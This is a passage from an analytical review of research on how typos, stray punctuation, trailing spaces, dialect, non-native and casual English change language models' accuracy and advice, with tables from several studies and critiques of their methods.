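Abedin, Qamar and colleagues (2025), in *ArithmAttack*, tested formatting at least as untidy as careless writing. They inserted full stops, commas, exclamation marks, question marks, semicolons and colons at random places in maths problems, without changing any words. The number of added marks equalled 10%, 30% or 50% of the word count. They gave the problems to eight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and told them to reason step by step. The table gives the models' accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

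| Model | Clean | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 82.3% | 81.0% | 78.8% | 77.0% |
| Mathstral (7B) | 77.6% | 75.5% | 71.3% | 70.7% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 75.4% | 73.3% | 73.1% | 72.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill (8B) | 73.8% | 73.8% | 70.4% | 67.2% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5B) | 61.1% | 56.0% | 52.7% | 49.4% |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 49.7% | 45.1% | 36.5% | 35.6% |
| Mistral (7B) | 42.1% | 41.6% | 37.8% | 36.4% |
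| Zephyr (7B) | 23.3% | 18.0% | 18.0% | 10.1% |

Across the eight models, scores fell by an average of 2.6 points at the 10% rate, 5.8 at 30% and 8.3 at 50%. Going from 30% to 50% lowered scores about as much as the first 10% did, so each added mark did roughly half as much harm by then. Author inference predicts this slowdown, but scores were still falling at 50%. On MultiArith, a set of easier arithmetic problems, the average loss at 50% was larger, at 12.4 points.

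The added punctuation also changed many more answers than one would guess from these losses. Averaged over the three rates, Mistral failed about 40% of the GSM8K problems it had previously solved, yet its score fell by only 3.5 points, so it must also have solved many problems it had previously got wrong. Most of the changes therefore cancelled out, as one would expect if altered text or chance leads the model to work through a problem differently. If the punctuation mainly made the model imitate a weaker writer, most of the changes should have been for the worse. Abedin and colleagues don't report what happens when a model answers the clean problems twice, so the share due to chance is unknown.

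They also didn't test a neutral change for comparison. A careless typist might add a stray comma every ten words or so, but a random punctuation mark for every two words looks more like a corrupted file than poor writing.

### What a trailing space does

A space at the end of a prompt is invisible to most users, but it can change how a model continues the text. *Token Alignment via Character Matching for Subword Completion* (2024) explains that most tokenizers attach a space to the front of the word that follows it. For example, they split "I like" into "I" and " like". If the prompt ends with "I" and a space, that space becomes its own token, which the model rarely saw before an ordinary word in training. The usual next token, " like", would now produce two spaces, so the model would have to use the less usual "like" without a space.

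*From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) gives an example in which a model completes the proverb "In the kingdom of the blind, the" but fails to when a space is added at the end. Careful writers can run into the same problem without typing a space. *Are you going to finish that?* (2026) finds that in languages that don't reliably put spaces between words, prompts often end in the middle of what would have been a longer token, and that the continuations are then much worse.

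Untidy formatting can lower scores severely when a model continues a text directly. *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model on HumanEval with nine prompt endings that meant the same thing. The share of problems it solved at the first attempt ranged from 0% to 34%, and fell almost to zero when the prompt ended with a space and a line break, or with two line breaks.

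Chat models have some protection from trailing spaces because chat software normally adds markers after the user's message, so the reply doesn't have to continue directly from the space. Some software also deletes spaces at the start and end of a message. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes a precaution in lm-eval, a widely used evaluation program, which moves a trailing space from the prompt to the start of the expected answer.

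A model could also infer very little about a writer's care or ability from trailing white space (spaces, tabs or line breaks), because it is so common. Pister and colleagues found it in 30% of the prompts in their collection of programmers' code, even though OpenAI's documentation warned that it could make answers worse. The way the text splits into tokens is enough to explain why a trailing space can ruin an answer.

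### Neutral and careless changes in the same study

Salinas and Morstatter (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, tested both kinds of change on GPT-3.5, using 11,000 questions from 11 tasks. An extra space at the start or end of the prompt changed more than 500 answers but lowered accuracy only from 78.6% to 78.5% or 78.4%. Rewording the question as a command, a neutral change, lowered it to 78.3%. Asking for the answer as CSV (a plain format for tables) instead of the standard prompt's Python list lowered it to 73.2%.

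Some of those 500 changes may have been due to chance. In *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) scored five other models twice on the same clean questions, and 7.5% of the answers flipped between runs. In the same study, removing capitals and punctuation lowered scores by an average of 2.7% relative to the clean score.

The neutral changes in Salinas and Morstatter's test lowered scores at least as much as the one careless-looking extra space, but they were also much bigger changes. Switching from a Python list to CSV, for example, changes what the model has to write.

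Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, come closer to a matched comparison. They alter prompts with careless layout (extra or missing spaces, random capitals and extra punctuation), with keyboard typos, or with synonyms, and use a number k to set how many changes they make. They then calculate an approximate upper limit on how far each change can shift the log probability of the correct answer:

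|change in log probability| ≤ ‖gradient‖ × ‖change in internal state‖

The gradient measures how strongly the log probability responds to small changes in the model's internal state. The limit is the size of the gradient multiplied by the size of the actual change. It applies only to the size of the shift in log probability, so it can't show whether careless layout makes the right answer more or less likely. Edits with the same k can also differ in size, since one random capital alters a single letter and one synonym replaces a whole word. A synonym is also a neutral change of wording rather than formatting. The models were small, with at most 4 billion parameters.

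No published study seems to have compared neutral and careless formatting changes of the same size. An experimenter could replace the same colons with tidy dashes in one version of a prompt and with misplaced semicolons in another, then compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two versions to check whether they are equally unfamiliar to it. If they are, and the careless version still loses more points on average, unfamiliar formatting would be a much less convincing explanation for the lower scores.

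## Do casual, dialect and non-native English lower answer quality?

Casual, dialect and non-native English usually lower answer quality, but the size of the loss depends heavily on who or what wrote the prompts. When fluent non-native speakers wrote them, models lost about a point or less on questions with a right answer. When a program rewrote exam questions in beginner's English, models lost 13 to 21 points. When speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) rewrote reasoning questions in their own dialect, models lost about 7 points on average.

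A non-native speaker might ask, "My father take warfarin. He can take also ibuprofen for pain of knee?" The spelling is correct, so the model gets familiar tokens in an unfamiliar order. The grammar is also better evidence about the writer than a typo, because everyone mistypes but few native speakers would write "my father take". If models judge the writer and answer accordingly, non-native English should lower answer quality at least as much as typos do.

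Missing information is also a more likely explanation for lower scores with these kinds of writing. Rewording a prompt into casual or non-native English may make it ask for less than the original or for something slightly different. A model can then get a lower score even if it answers the new version perfectly well.

### Prompts by fluent non-native speakers

In *Native Design Bias*, Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2024) collected 12,519 prompts from 124 native and non-native English speakers rather than rewriting prompts artificially. Each writer saw a task and the answer the prompt should lead to, then wrote the prompt or the missing part of it. The researchers gave the prompts to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku, Claude Sonnet and a small Qwen model.

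On tasks with an objective answer, GPT-4o scored 94% for native writers and 93% for non-native writers, and Qwen scored 83% and 82%. Sonnet's gap was statistically significant, but its scores for both groups round to 87%. The other two models showed no significant gap. On the one subjective task, which used food reviews, all five models did better with non-native writers. GPT-4o scored 84% for them and 77% for native writers, mainly because it tended to interpret native speakers' reviews as more positive than the writers intended. This result is evidence against a general tendency to give worse answers to non-native writers.

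Most of the writers rated their English at C1 or C2, the top two of the six levels on the European scale for language learners. The results therefore provide little evidence about people who struggle with English.

Reusens and colleagues also instructed the models to respond as if to a native or a non-native speaker, and sometimes gave the wrong label. Sonnet scored 87% to 88% with the "native" label and 63% with the "non-native" label, whoever had actually written the prompt. The "non-native" label lowered its score by about 25 points, while the writing made a difference of at most one point. Sonnet lost some of those points by answering questions in Spanish, French or Indonesian. This was a clumsy adaptation to the user rather than an imitation of a non-native writer's mistakes. Haiku lost a few points because it discussed the options instead of giving only the answer. GPT-4o scored 93%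 or 94% with either label.

An explicit label is much stronger evidence than a few odd phrases, so the researchers also had the models guess whether the writer was a native speaker before answering. The GPT models could cite grammatical errors and awkward phrasing as signs of a non-native writer. Guessing first lowered GPT-4o's scores for everyone, perhaps by complicating the task, but the gap between the groups stayed at one percentage point (85% and 84%). GPT-3.5's gap grew to three. The models could evidently infer something about the writer, but the inference had almost no effect on GPT-4o's accuracy.

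### Beginner's English combined with typos

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, tested much weaker English. They used the method from *Trans-EnV* (2025), in which a language model rewrites standard English into other varieties, to imitate questions from beginners whose first language is Arabic, French, German, Japanese, Mandarin, Portuguese, Russian or Spanish. They then added keyboard errors with MulTypo.

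The table shows accuracy on MMLU exam questions. The figures for beginner's English are averages over the eight first languages, calculated from the scores Liu and colleagues report. The last column is a prediction, explained below.

| Model | Standard English | Beginner's English | Typos in 70% of words | Both | Both, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85.7% | 70.4% | 80.8% | 66.0% | 66.7% |
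| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83.6% | 67.2% | 77.3% | 62.7% | 62.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.2% | 56.4% | 62.6% | 50.9% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 69.2% | 48.6% | 50.1% | 42.2% | 38.4% |

GPT-5.2 scored about 15 points lower when prompts were written in beginner's English, three times the drop from typos in 70% of the words. When 10% of the words had typos, a more realistic rate, its score fell by less than one point.

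Much of the loss from beginner's English is probably due to missing information. On the school maths problems in GSM8K, the rewriting lowered all four models' scores by roughly 19 to 22 points. Typos in 70% of words lowered the strongest models' scores on the same problems by 5 to 7 points and the weaker models' by 18 to 19. If beginner's English were mainly hard to read, the stronger models should have lost fewer points from it too. The similar losses suggest that the rewriting removed or changed something the answer depended on. The ranking of the languages also supports this explanation, since the French version lowered every model's score the least and the Arabic and Spanish versions lowered it the most.

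Rewriting an exam question in beginner's English could change its meaning. A beginner's vocabulary doesn't include "negligence" or "jurisdiction", and a simpler word may blur the distinction the question tests. *Trans-EnV* reports that human evaluators confirmed the linguistic validity of its rewrites, but a rewrite can be convincing beginner's English and still change the question.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the harm from beginner's English and the harm from typos add up. They took the sum of the accuracy losses from each alone and subtracted the loss from both together, so a positive result means the combination did less harm than the sum. On MMLU they report positive results for all four models. For GPT-5.2 they report an average of about 11 points, but their published accuracies give less than one. The result is clear for Llama, whose separate losses at the highest typo rate add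 up to about 40 points, while its combined loss was 27.

Reading failure can explain most of this, if we assume that beginner's English and typos independently make some questions unanswerable and that the model guesses among the four options on those questions. In standard English, GPT-5.2 scores 60.7 points above the 25% it would get by guessing. Beginner's English leaves 75% of that margin and typos leave 92%, so together they should leave about 69%, for a score of 66.7%. The actual score was 66.0%. The prediction is also within a point for DeepSeek and Qwen, but Llama scored about 4 points higher than predicted.

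Typos lowered GPT-5.2's score by 4.4 points in beginner's English, almost as much as the 4.9 points in standard English. If errors hurt mainly by leading the model to infer that the writer was incompetent, typos should have done little further harm once the English was already at beginner's level. Of the four models, only Llama shows something like that levelling off. Its loss from typos fell from 19 points in standard English to about 6 in beginner's English.

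Results for open-ended tasks were less consistent. On IFEval, a test of whether answers follow instructions, typos harmed every model more than beginner's English did, and beginner's English lowered DeepSeek's score by less than one point. This may be because instructions keep more of their meaning than exam questions do when simplified, but beginner's English still lowered GPT-5.2's score by 14 points.

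Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o as an LLM judge to score other models' answers on MT-Bench, a set of conversations. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek lost more when both kinds of error were combined than the sum of their losses from each kind alone. With both kinds at their worst, average scores for helpfulness, correctness, depth and clarity all fell by about the same amount (0.75 to 0.77 points). If the models had been adapting to the user by simplifying their answers, depth should have fallen more than correctness, and clarity might even have improved. But a judge that gives an answer a low score on one measure may also mark it down on the others, so the even decline is only weak evidence against user adaptation.

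### Dialect in reasoning tasks

A dialect has its own regular grammar, so dialect features are not mistakes, even if they are rare in a model's training text. For *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) hired 13 AAVE speakers to reword 1,216 questions on programming, maths, logic and planning. The writers had to keep every number and condition, and those who reworded the programming tasks had a background in computer science. Other AAVE speakers checked that the rewordings sounded natural, and people who don't speak the dialect checked that they kept the essential information.

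Across 13 models, average accuracy fell from 59.7% to 52.9%. The table shows some of the individual results.

| Model | Standard English | AAVE |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 89.2% | 86.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5% | 81.0% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-4o, told to reason step by step | 82.6% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 66.3% | 59.9% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 48.9% | 48.0% |

The drop was statistically significant for every model except the small Llama 3 model. About four fifths of GPT-4o's 11.6-point loss came from the planning questions, where its accuracy fell from 78% to 31%. It lost no more than 5 points on any other kind of question. Telling it to reason step by step cut the loss on planning to 10 points. The reasoning model o1 also had a small loss, so working through a problem seems to help with dialect, although reasoning did not protect GPT-5.4 from typos.

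Lin and colleagues then tested whether the dialect lowered performance only because it was unfamiliar. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text a lower probability. For the larger Llama 3.1 model, the average was 9.4 for the standard questions and 17.5 for the AAVE versions. They damaged the standard questions with wrong, missing and extra letters and words until their perplexity exceeded that of the AAVE versions. At equal perplexity, the larger models did worse on AAVE than on the damaged text, so general unfamiliarity can't explain the whole loss in those models.

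Author inference could still play a part, but the mistakes suggest that models misread particular phrases. In one programming task, the AAVE version used the phrase "you gon' write a python function" and then gave the function's name. GPT-4o took this as a general statement and missed that it had to use the name. In maths problems, models misread comparisons such as "half as much as he be runnin'". Some errors may also come from missing information. Where the original prompt said to encode the answer, one writer put "wrap it up", which is natural in conversation but less precise.

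Another of their experiments also suggests that the model misreads the dialect, rather than answering worse because of what it infers about the writer. They used fixed rules to insert well-known AAVE grammar into the standard questions. Accuracy generally fell as they added more dialect features, but even the heaviest rule-based versions lowered it less than the human-written ones. Heavy use of AAVE grammar should be enough to show which dialect the writer speaks, so if the model were mainly reacting to the writer, the rule-based versions should have done about as much harm. They are easier to understand, however, because they keep most of the original phrasing. One weakness of this argument is that a mechanical imitation may not look like the work of a real AAVE speaker.

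Telling the models to rephrase the question in standard English before answering raised accuracy, but not to the level they usually reach on standard English questions. The remaining gap could come from misreading, since a model that misunderstands the question will carry the misunderstanding into its rephrasing. It could also come from author inference, because the original dialect is still in the prompt. Lin and colleagues cite earlier evidence of covert bias against AAVE speakers, so a judgement about the writer could also lower accuracy.

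Dialect also lowers scores on multiple-choice tests. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) reports drops of 7 to 20 points for Singaporean and African American English on MMLU questions that the models had answered correctly in standard English. Counting only those questions exaggerates the harm, because it leaves out questions that a model got wrong in standard English but right in dialect. Singaporean English raised perplexity the most and also lowered scores the most, as one would expect from a robustness failure.

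A model can recognise a dialect without adapting to it. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026), a Gemini Flash model with reasoning on identified features of the dialect well when asked to. Yet it used fewer of those features in its own replies than it did with reasoning off, and people clearly preferred the replies of a small GPT model. A recognition test therefore measures only part of a model's ability to adapt to users.

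### Casual questions and document search

People write more casually to chatbots than to other people. Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, compared customers' messages to human agents with messages to chatbots, using a Claude model to score style. The messages to humans scored 5.3% higher for grammar and 14.5% higher for politeness and formality, but the two sets of messages were about equally informative.

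Zhang and Yu trained a small model on messages to human agents and tested whether it could tell what chatbot users wanted. Adding both terse and formal rewrites to the training messages raised accuracy by 2.9%, although this tripled the amount of training data. Rewriting the users' messages in a more formal style before the model read them lowered accuracy by 1.9%, which makes it less likely that casual style itself was the problem. Zhang and Yu suggest that the rewriting lost small clues to what the user wanted.

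Casual wording does more harm in systems that search for documents before answering. In these systems, a program called a retriever finds relevant passages and gives them to the language model. The retriever typically turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers and picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Any change in wording can therefore change which passages the model receives.

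Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Style*, tested two retrievers and nine language models on four sets of factual questions. GPT-4o-mini reworded the questions to be more casual, more polite or harder to read. For example, it turned a question about who wrote a novel into one that began with "Hey" and ended with "I'm kinda curious!". In other versions, the researchers added typos or translated the questions into Afrikaans and back. The table gives the average relative drop in correct answers when the models used the better retriever.

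| Change to the question | PopQA | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More casual | 11.9% | 10.5% | 19.4% | 7.3% |
| More polite | 8.6% | 4.7% | 9.8% | 4.1% |
| Harder to read | 18.2% | 15.2% | 14.5% | 17.1% |
| Typos | 20.6% | 10.1% | 8.1% | 11.5% |
| Translated and back | 33.9% | 26.6% | 27.9% | 22.2% |

The harder-to-read versions are a useful control because they sound, if anything, more educated. One calls a new film an "upcoming cinematic production". They still lowered answer quality more than casual wording did on three of the four question sets, which is the opposite of what we would expect if models gave worse answers because they inferred a less educated author.

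Casual wording lowers answer quality mostly by making the retriever less likely to find passages that contain the answer. On MS MARCO, a set of real search queries, it reduced how often the answer appeared in the top five passages by 40% for the weaker retriever and 16% for the better one. On PopQA, scores fell by an average of 22.5% with retrieval and 10.8% without it across all kinds of rewording. Casual wording alone made almost no difference when the models answered without retrieval, so they could interpret casual questions, at least short factual ones.

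The scoring exaggerates some of these losses. Cao and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it contained the expected text. By this method, the largest Qwen model's score fell 21% on casual MS MARCO questions, but it fell only 4% when an LLM judged the answers. Many of the answers behind the larger drop were probably correct but worded differently.

Rewording can also damage the question itself. Human annotators checked a sample of 250 rewrites and found that about 95% still had the same answer as the original. In one published example, translating a question into Afrikaans and back changed a ship's name from "Blankney" to "Blankey", which could easily cause retrieval errors.

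### Do weak prompts get weak writing in return?

A model has much more room to match the writer's level when asked for an email or a story than when asked a factual question. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) used such writing requests to find out which features of non-native English matter most.

They took writing requests that people had sent to chatbots in Chinese, and had a language model translate each one into English at several levels of skill. They set a level from 1 (very poor) to 4 (excellent) for each of five dimensions, which come from a guide for marking learners' essays:

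- **Content:** relevance and depth of ideas.
- **Organization:** logical order and coherence.
- **Vocabulary:** range and choice of words.
- **Language use:** grammar and sentence construction.
- **Mechanics:** spelling, punctuation, capitals and layout.

The resulting collection, FABLE, contains 190,911 versions of the prompts. Zhou and colleagues picked 5,000 at random and gave them to 34 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. An LLM judge scored the answers from 1 to 5.

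Prompts full of surface errors, such as misspellings and bad grammar, did not lead to answers with systematically more of them. But prompts with weaker content, organization or vocabulary got answers that were weaker in the same respects. Zhou and colleagues measured this mirroring in only three models, while the results on surface errors and overall quality cover all 34.

More fluent prompts also got better answers overall. Each extra point a prompt scored on one dimension went with 0.04 to 0.14 more points of answer quality. For comparison, a model ten times as large scored about 0.21 points higher. The estimates cover four dimensions and leave out organization, which overlapped too much with the others. If the four effects add up, moving a prompt from the lowest level to the highest on all four would raise the answer's score by roughly 0.8 to 1.4 points. That is a large difference on a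 five-point scale, but the lowest level describes writing in which communication often breaks down.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that surface mistakes matter less than higher-level qualities such as content and vocabulary. Their results support this for what models copy from a request, but not for how good the answers are. Content and mechanics, which includes spelling and punctuation, had the two largest effects on overall quality. The effect of mechanics remained positive when they compared pairs of similar requests, again with only three models. Evidently, a model can give a worse answer to a misspelled request even when it doesn't copy the misspellings.

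The effect of content may come mostly from missing information. For the lowest level, the translating model was told to make the ideas "vague, off-topic, or insufficient to evaluate". The judge scored the answer against a good translation of the original request, not the version the answering model received. Suppose the original asks for an email of about 120 words and a weak translation leaves out the length. A model that writes an excellent 300-word email could lose marks for ignoring an instruction it never received.

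There is some evidence against this objection. In Zhou and colleagues' published example, even the weakest translation keeps the word limit and every other instruction. People who checked 100 translations gave them an average of 4.13 out of 5 for preserving the meaning, and translations with lower content levels scored no worse. But that average implies that some translations lost information, and 100 is a small sample.

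The measurements are also rough. The judge's scores for answer quality had a correlation of 0.55 with human scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The fluency model's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the known levels of 656 learners' texts. Random grading errors would tend to hide real effects, but a judge that consistently scores a certain style higher could create false ones.

The mirroring results have another statistical problem. They suggest that prompts with *better* grammar and mechanics got answers with slightly lower fluency scores, which is hard to explain. This part of the analysis included organization, even though it overlaps with the other dimensions. When several qualities rise and fall together, a regression (a statistical method for separating their effects) can overstate the effect of one and show a misleading negative effect for another. The general finding that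 weak prompts got weak answers is therefore more reliable than the separate figures for each dimension.

The models didn't copy users' spelling and grammar errors, which is evidence against the idea that author inference leads them to write as the user would. Author inference could still lead them to give careless writers correctly spelled but less helpful replies, as people might on a forum. That would explain the effect of mechanics on quality, but so would difficulty in reading the prompt. The mirroring of vocabulary is consistent with user adaptation, since simpler words may suit someone who writes simply, but models could also be reusing words from the prompt. For content, a vague request is enough to explain a vague answer.

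A prompt's wording can affect the style of the document a model writes, even when the prompt is in fluent English. *It's How You Ask* (2026) found that prompts with hedges, tag questions ("isn't it?") and expressive adjectives, a style associated with women, led models to write simpler and less formal documents. It also found that copying the prompt's complexity did not explain the effect. Models may have been matching the user's voice, which can help in a personal letter but hurt in a job application. The study gives no sign that the documents were less accurate.

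In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) had 16 models take over one speaker's part in existing conversations. The models matched the other speaker's style, often more closely than the original human had. Base models generally did this more than chat models, for example by reusing more of the other speaker's words. This suggests that the matching comes from learning to predict text, as author inference assumes, rather than from training to please users. But the study measured features such as length and word choice, so it doesn't show whether models also pick up a speaker's ignorance.

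## Do writing errors change the advice people get?

Writing errors change the advice chatbots give, but most of the changes are small, and many make the advice neither clearly better nor clearly worse. In a test of advice on graduate schools, typos made answers slightly shorter and warmer but did not change how many schools the models named. In a test with patients' messages, typos often changed whether the models advised treating a problem at home, but the changes did not consistently favour less care.

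An answer can become shorter, simpler, warmer or more cautious without becoming wrong, so scoring answers only as right or wrong would miss much of the effect of writing errors. Researchers therefore ask models for open-ended advice and compare the answers' length, number of options, specificity, warmth or the actions recommended.

### A test with graduate-school applicants

*Disentangling Writing-Style Bias in LLMs* (2026), an anonymous conference submission, tested requests for advice on where to apply to graduate school. Its ten scenarios cover subjects from computer science to law and fine arts. Each one fixes the applicant's grades, test scores and experience, and the researchers varied three features of the writing:

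- **Complexity**, at four levels from simple to highly formal.
- **Typos**, in 0%, 5%, 12% or 20% of eligible words. Short words and numbers were not eligible.
- **Word confusions**, with none, two to three, or five to seven per prompt. These are slips that a spelling checker often misses, such as "except" for "accept" or "could of" for "could have".

They measured complexity with the Flesch–Kincaid formula, which estimates the American school grade a reader needs:

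grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The formula doesn't measure how well someone writes. "My father takes warfarin. Can he also take ibuprofen for a sore knee?" has nothing wrong with it, but it scores at about grade 5, in the study's simplest band.

A Claude model rewrote each request at the other levels of complexity, and a GPT model checked that the facts and the question had stayed the same. Combining every level of each feature with every level of the others gave 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 versions. Each typo level appeared equally often with each level of complexity, so the effects of typos and complexity can be separated. Ten scenarios and three ways of phrasing the request brought the total to 1,440 prompts.

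Four budget or mid-range chat models (GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Mistral Small) answered each prompt three times. Five requests failed, which left 17,275 answers.

A program counted the words and the schools in each answer and looked up the schools' rankings. An LLM judge scored encouragement, respectfulness and specificity from 1 to 5. Its input was only the answer, so typos in the prompt couldn't bias its scores directly. The table shows the estimated change in the answers between the lowest and highest level of each feature, adjusted for prompt length. A dash means no statistically significant change.

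| Measure | Complexity | Typos | Word confusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | +24 words | −27 words | −13 words |
| Schools named | −1.3 | – | – |
| Average prestige (up to 100) | +1.1 | – | – |
| Specificity (1 to 5) | −0.43 | – | – |
| Encouragement (1 to 5) | – | +0.08 | +0.06 |
| Respectfulness (1 to 5) | – | – | – |

### What typos changed

Typos shortened the answers of all four models. Even with errors in a fifth of the eligible words, the 27-word loss amounted to about one long sentence.

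The extra warmth, a rise of 0.08 on a five-point scale, was too small to notice in a single answer. A separate program that classifies text as positive or negative also rated the answers more positive when the prompts had more typos or word confusions. In analyses of individual models, though, typos made only Claude Haiku's answers significantly more encouraging.

The number of schools hardly changed. Judging by the margins of error for the study's other estimates, even the highest typo rate shifted the average by no more than about a quarter of a school in either direction. The schools were also as prestigious as before, and the advice was as specific.

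The study concludes that typos affect tone but not substance. However, its measures of substance don't cover whether the models were equally candid about applicants' chances. In the published examples, the applicant admits to a weakness, such as having few publications, and asks whether admissions committees will mind. An answer that left out a frank warning would be shorter and sound warmer, but it could still name the same schools in the same detail.

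### What formal prose changed

The finding about formal prose is less secure than the finding about typos because it depends on the adjustment for prompt length. The most formal prompts averaged 162 words, while the other three levels averaged 115 to 118. Before the adjustment, the most formal prompts got about 0.8 more schools than the simplest ones. The figure of 1.3 fewer schools is an estimate of the difference between formal and simple prompts of equal length.

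People who write in an elaborate style usually also write more words, so the result without an adjustment for length is probably closer to what they would get.

The adjustment may also be inaccurate. It has to estimate the effect of length partly from differences between the scenarios, and a longer scenario might get more schools because of its subject. Comparing the three levels with almost equal lengths would avoid most of this problem, but the study doesn't report that comparison.

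The effect also varied by model. Before the adjustment, only Mistral named fewer schools when the prompt was more formal. After the adjustment, Claude and Gemini did too, while GPT-5.4 Mini showed no significant change.

The drop in specificity is more convincing because it appears both before the adjustment (0.11 points) and after it (0.43 points). Part of the drop may come from the rewriting, though, because broader questions can lead to longer and more general answers. The most formal version of the computer-science request includes a question about how research strengths "and institutional priorities" would affect the applicant's chances, and the original doesn't mention institutional priorities.

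### Small effects on accuracy

The same study applied its 48 versions to three sets of questions with right answers: HotpotQA (questions that require facts from several passages), ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and GSM8K (maths problems). Raising the typo rate from zero to its highest level lowered accuracy on GSM8K by about 0.6 percentage points. Typos had no significant effect on the other two sets, and word confusions had no significant effect on any of the three.

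These losses are much smaller than GPT-5.4's losses in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*. In that experiment, unlike this one, typos could change numbers. This experiment also used only questions whose four rewrites all passed the researchers' check, which excluded more than 80% of each set. The models solved about 97% of the remaining maths problems, so these were probably easier than average.

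Complexity had slightly larger effects. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four models, calculated from the scores in the study.

| Questions | Simple | Casual | Educated | Highly formal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 73.8% | 74.2% | 73.6% | 73.5% |
| ARC-Challenge | 93.3% | 93.8% | 94.7% | 92.2% |
| GSM8K | 97.5% | 98.6% | 96.1% | 97.6% |

The study concludes that moderately formal wording works best, but its GSM8K scores don't fit that conclusion well. The casual version scored highest on GSM8K, and the educated version, which is also moderate, scored lowest.

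The sample is also small, with only 100 questions each from GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, and each question had a single rewrite at each level of complexity. If one rewrite was confusing, all the models might fail it at every typo level, which would lower the score for that level of complexity by one point. A few awkward rewrites could therefore produce the entire pattern.

### User adaptation or imitation?

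The results for typos fit user adaptation better than imitation of a weak writer. A model that imitated a weak writer should have given worse advice, with fewer schools or vaguer reasons for choosing them. The replies to prompts with typos showed neither problem. They were slightly shorter and more encouraging, as one might expect if the model took the typos as a sign of a hurried or nervous user. However, in FABLE, the collection of writing requests at different skill levels, prompts with worse mechanics got lower-rated answers.

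Nor did the models become less respectful, although other research has found condescending answers to users described as uneducated.

The results don't prove that models adapt their answers to users. People who type casually on forums may well get short, friendly replies, and a model could reproduce that pattern after inferring what kind of person wrote the prompt.

The answers could also seem warmer because they are shorter. If the missing sentence is usually a caveat, the rest of the answer will seem more positive even if the model added nothing reassuring.

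Robustness failure is a less natural explanation. Misreading parts of the applicant's profile would have left the model with less to write about, which could shorten the answer. But it should also have made it harder to give the detailed insights about particular programmes needed for the judge's top specificity scores.

The study tested only chat models and did not vary who would read the answer, so it can't distinguish a model adapting its answer to the user from a model inferring what kind of person wrote the prompt and imitating the replies such a person would typically get.

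### Patients' messages

Medical advice can be tested more strictly because researchers can compare a model's recommendations with those of clinicians. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages in ways meant to leave the medical facts unchanged. They used 61 cancer cases written by GPT-4, each with a short medical record and a question from the patient, and 147 health questions from Reddit.

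They made nine altered versions of each case. Simple rules produced five of them:

- typos in 3% of the characters
- extra spaces or line breaks at 1.5% of positions
- exclamation marks in place of full stops
- all lower case
- all capitals

Llama-3-8B, a small open model, wrote the other four. It swapped the patient's gender, removed signs of gender, made the message sound uncertain ("I think I've developed a rash") or added colourful language ("Oh god, I've developed a rash").

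GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, a medical model, then answered each message three times. Llama-3-8B labelled each answer by whether it recommended that the patient manage the problem at home, see a clinician, or get a further clinical resource.

A model can give different advice when it gets the same message twice, so Gourabathina and colleagues subtracted the changes that occurred when they repeated the message. The table shows the remaining changes in whether the model advised the patient to manage at home. All figures are percentage points, averaged over the models and both sets of cases. The last column shows changes to recommending home care that contradicted the clinicians' advice, which was available for 80% of the cancer cases and 60% of the Reddit questions.

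| Alteration | Advice changed | Changed to home care | Wrongly changed to home care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

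Colourful language had the largest effect in all three columns. It also added the most to the messages, about 17 words on average. The prompt for the rewrite included an instruction to use words such as "really" and "very", which can make a symptom sound more severe. Some of the changes in advice may therefore be reasonable responses to a different message.

Typos changed the advice about as often as most of the other alterations, but the evidence that they led to less care is weak. Switches to home care rose by 1.0 point with a margin of error of 2.6, so the true effect could be zero. Wrong switches to home care rose by 1.8 points with a margin of 1.6, barely distinguishable from zero. Lower-case text, also common in casual typing, had a clearer effect.

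The figures for home care also count changes in only one direction. If both of the first two columns are shares of all cases, as the definitions suggest, colourful language produced about as many extra changes away from home care as towards it (12.9 − 6.5 = 6.4). Most of the extra changes from typos were away from home care, while nearly all of those from lower case were towards it.

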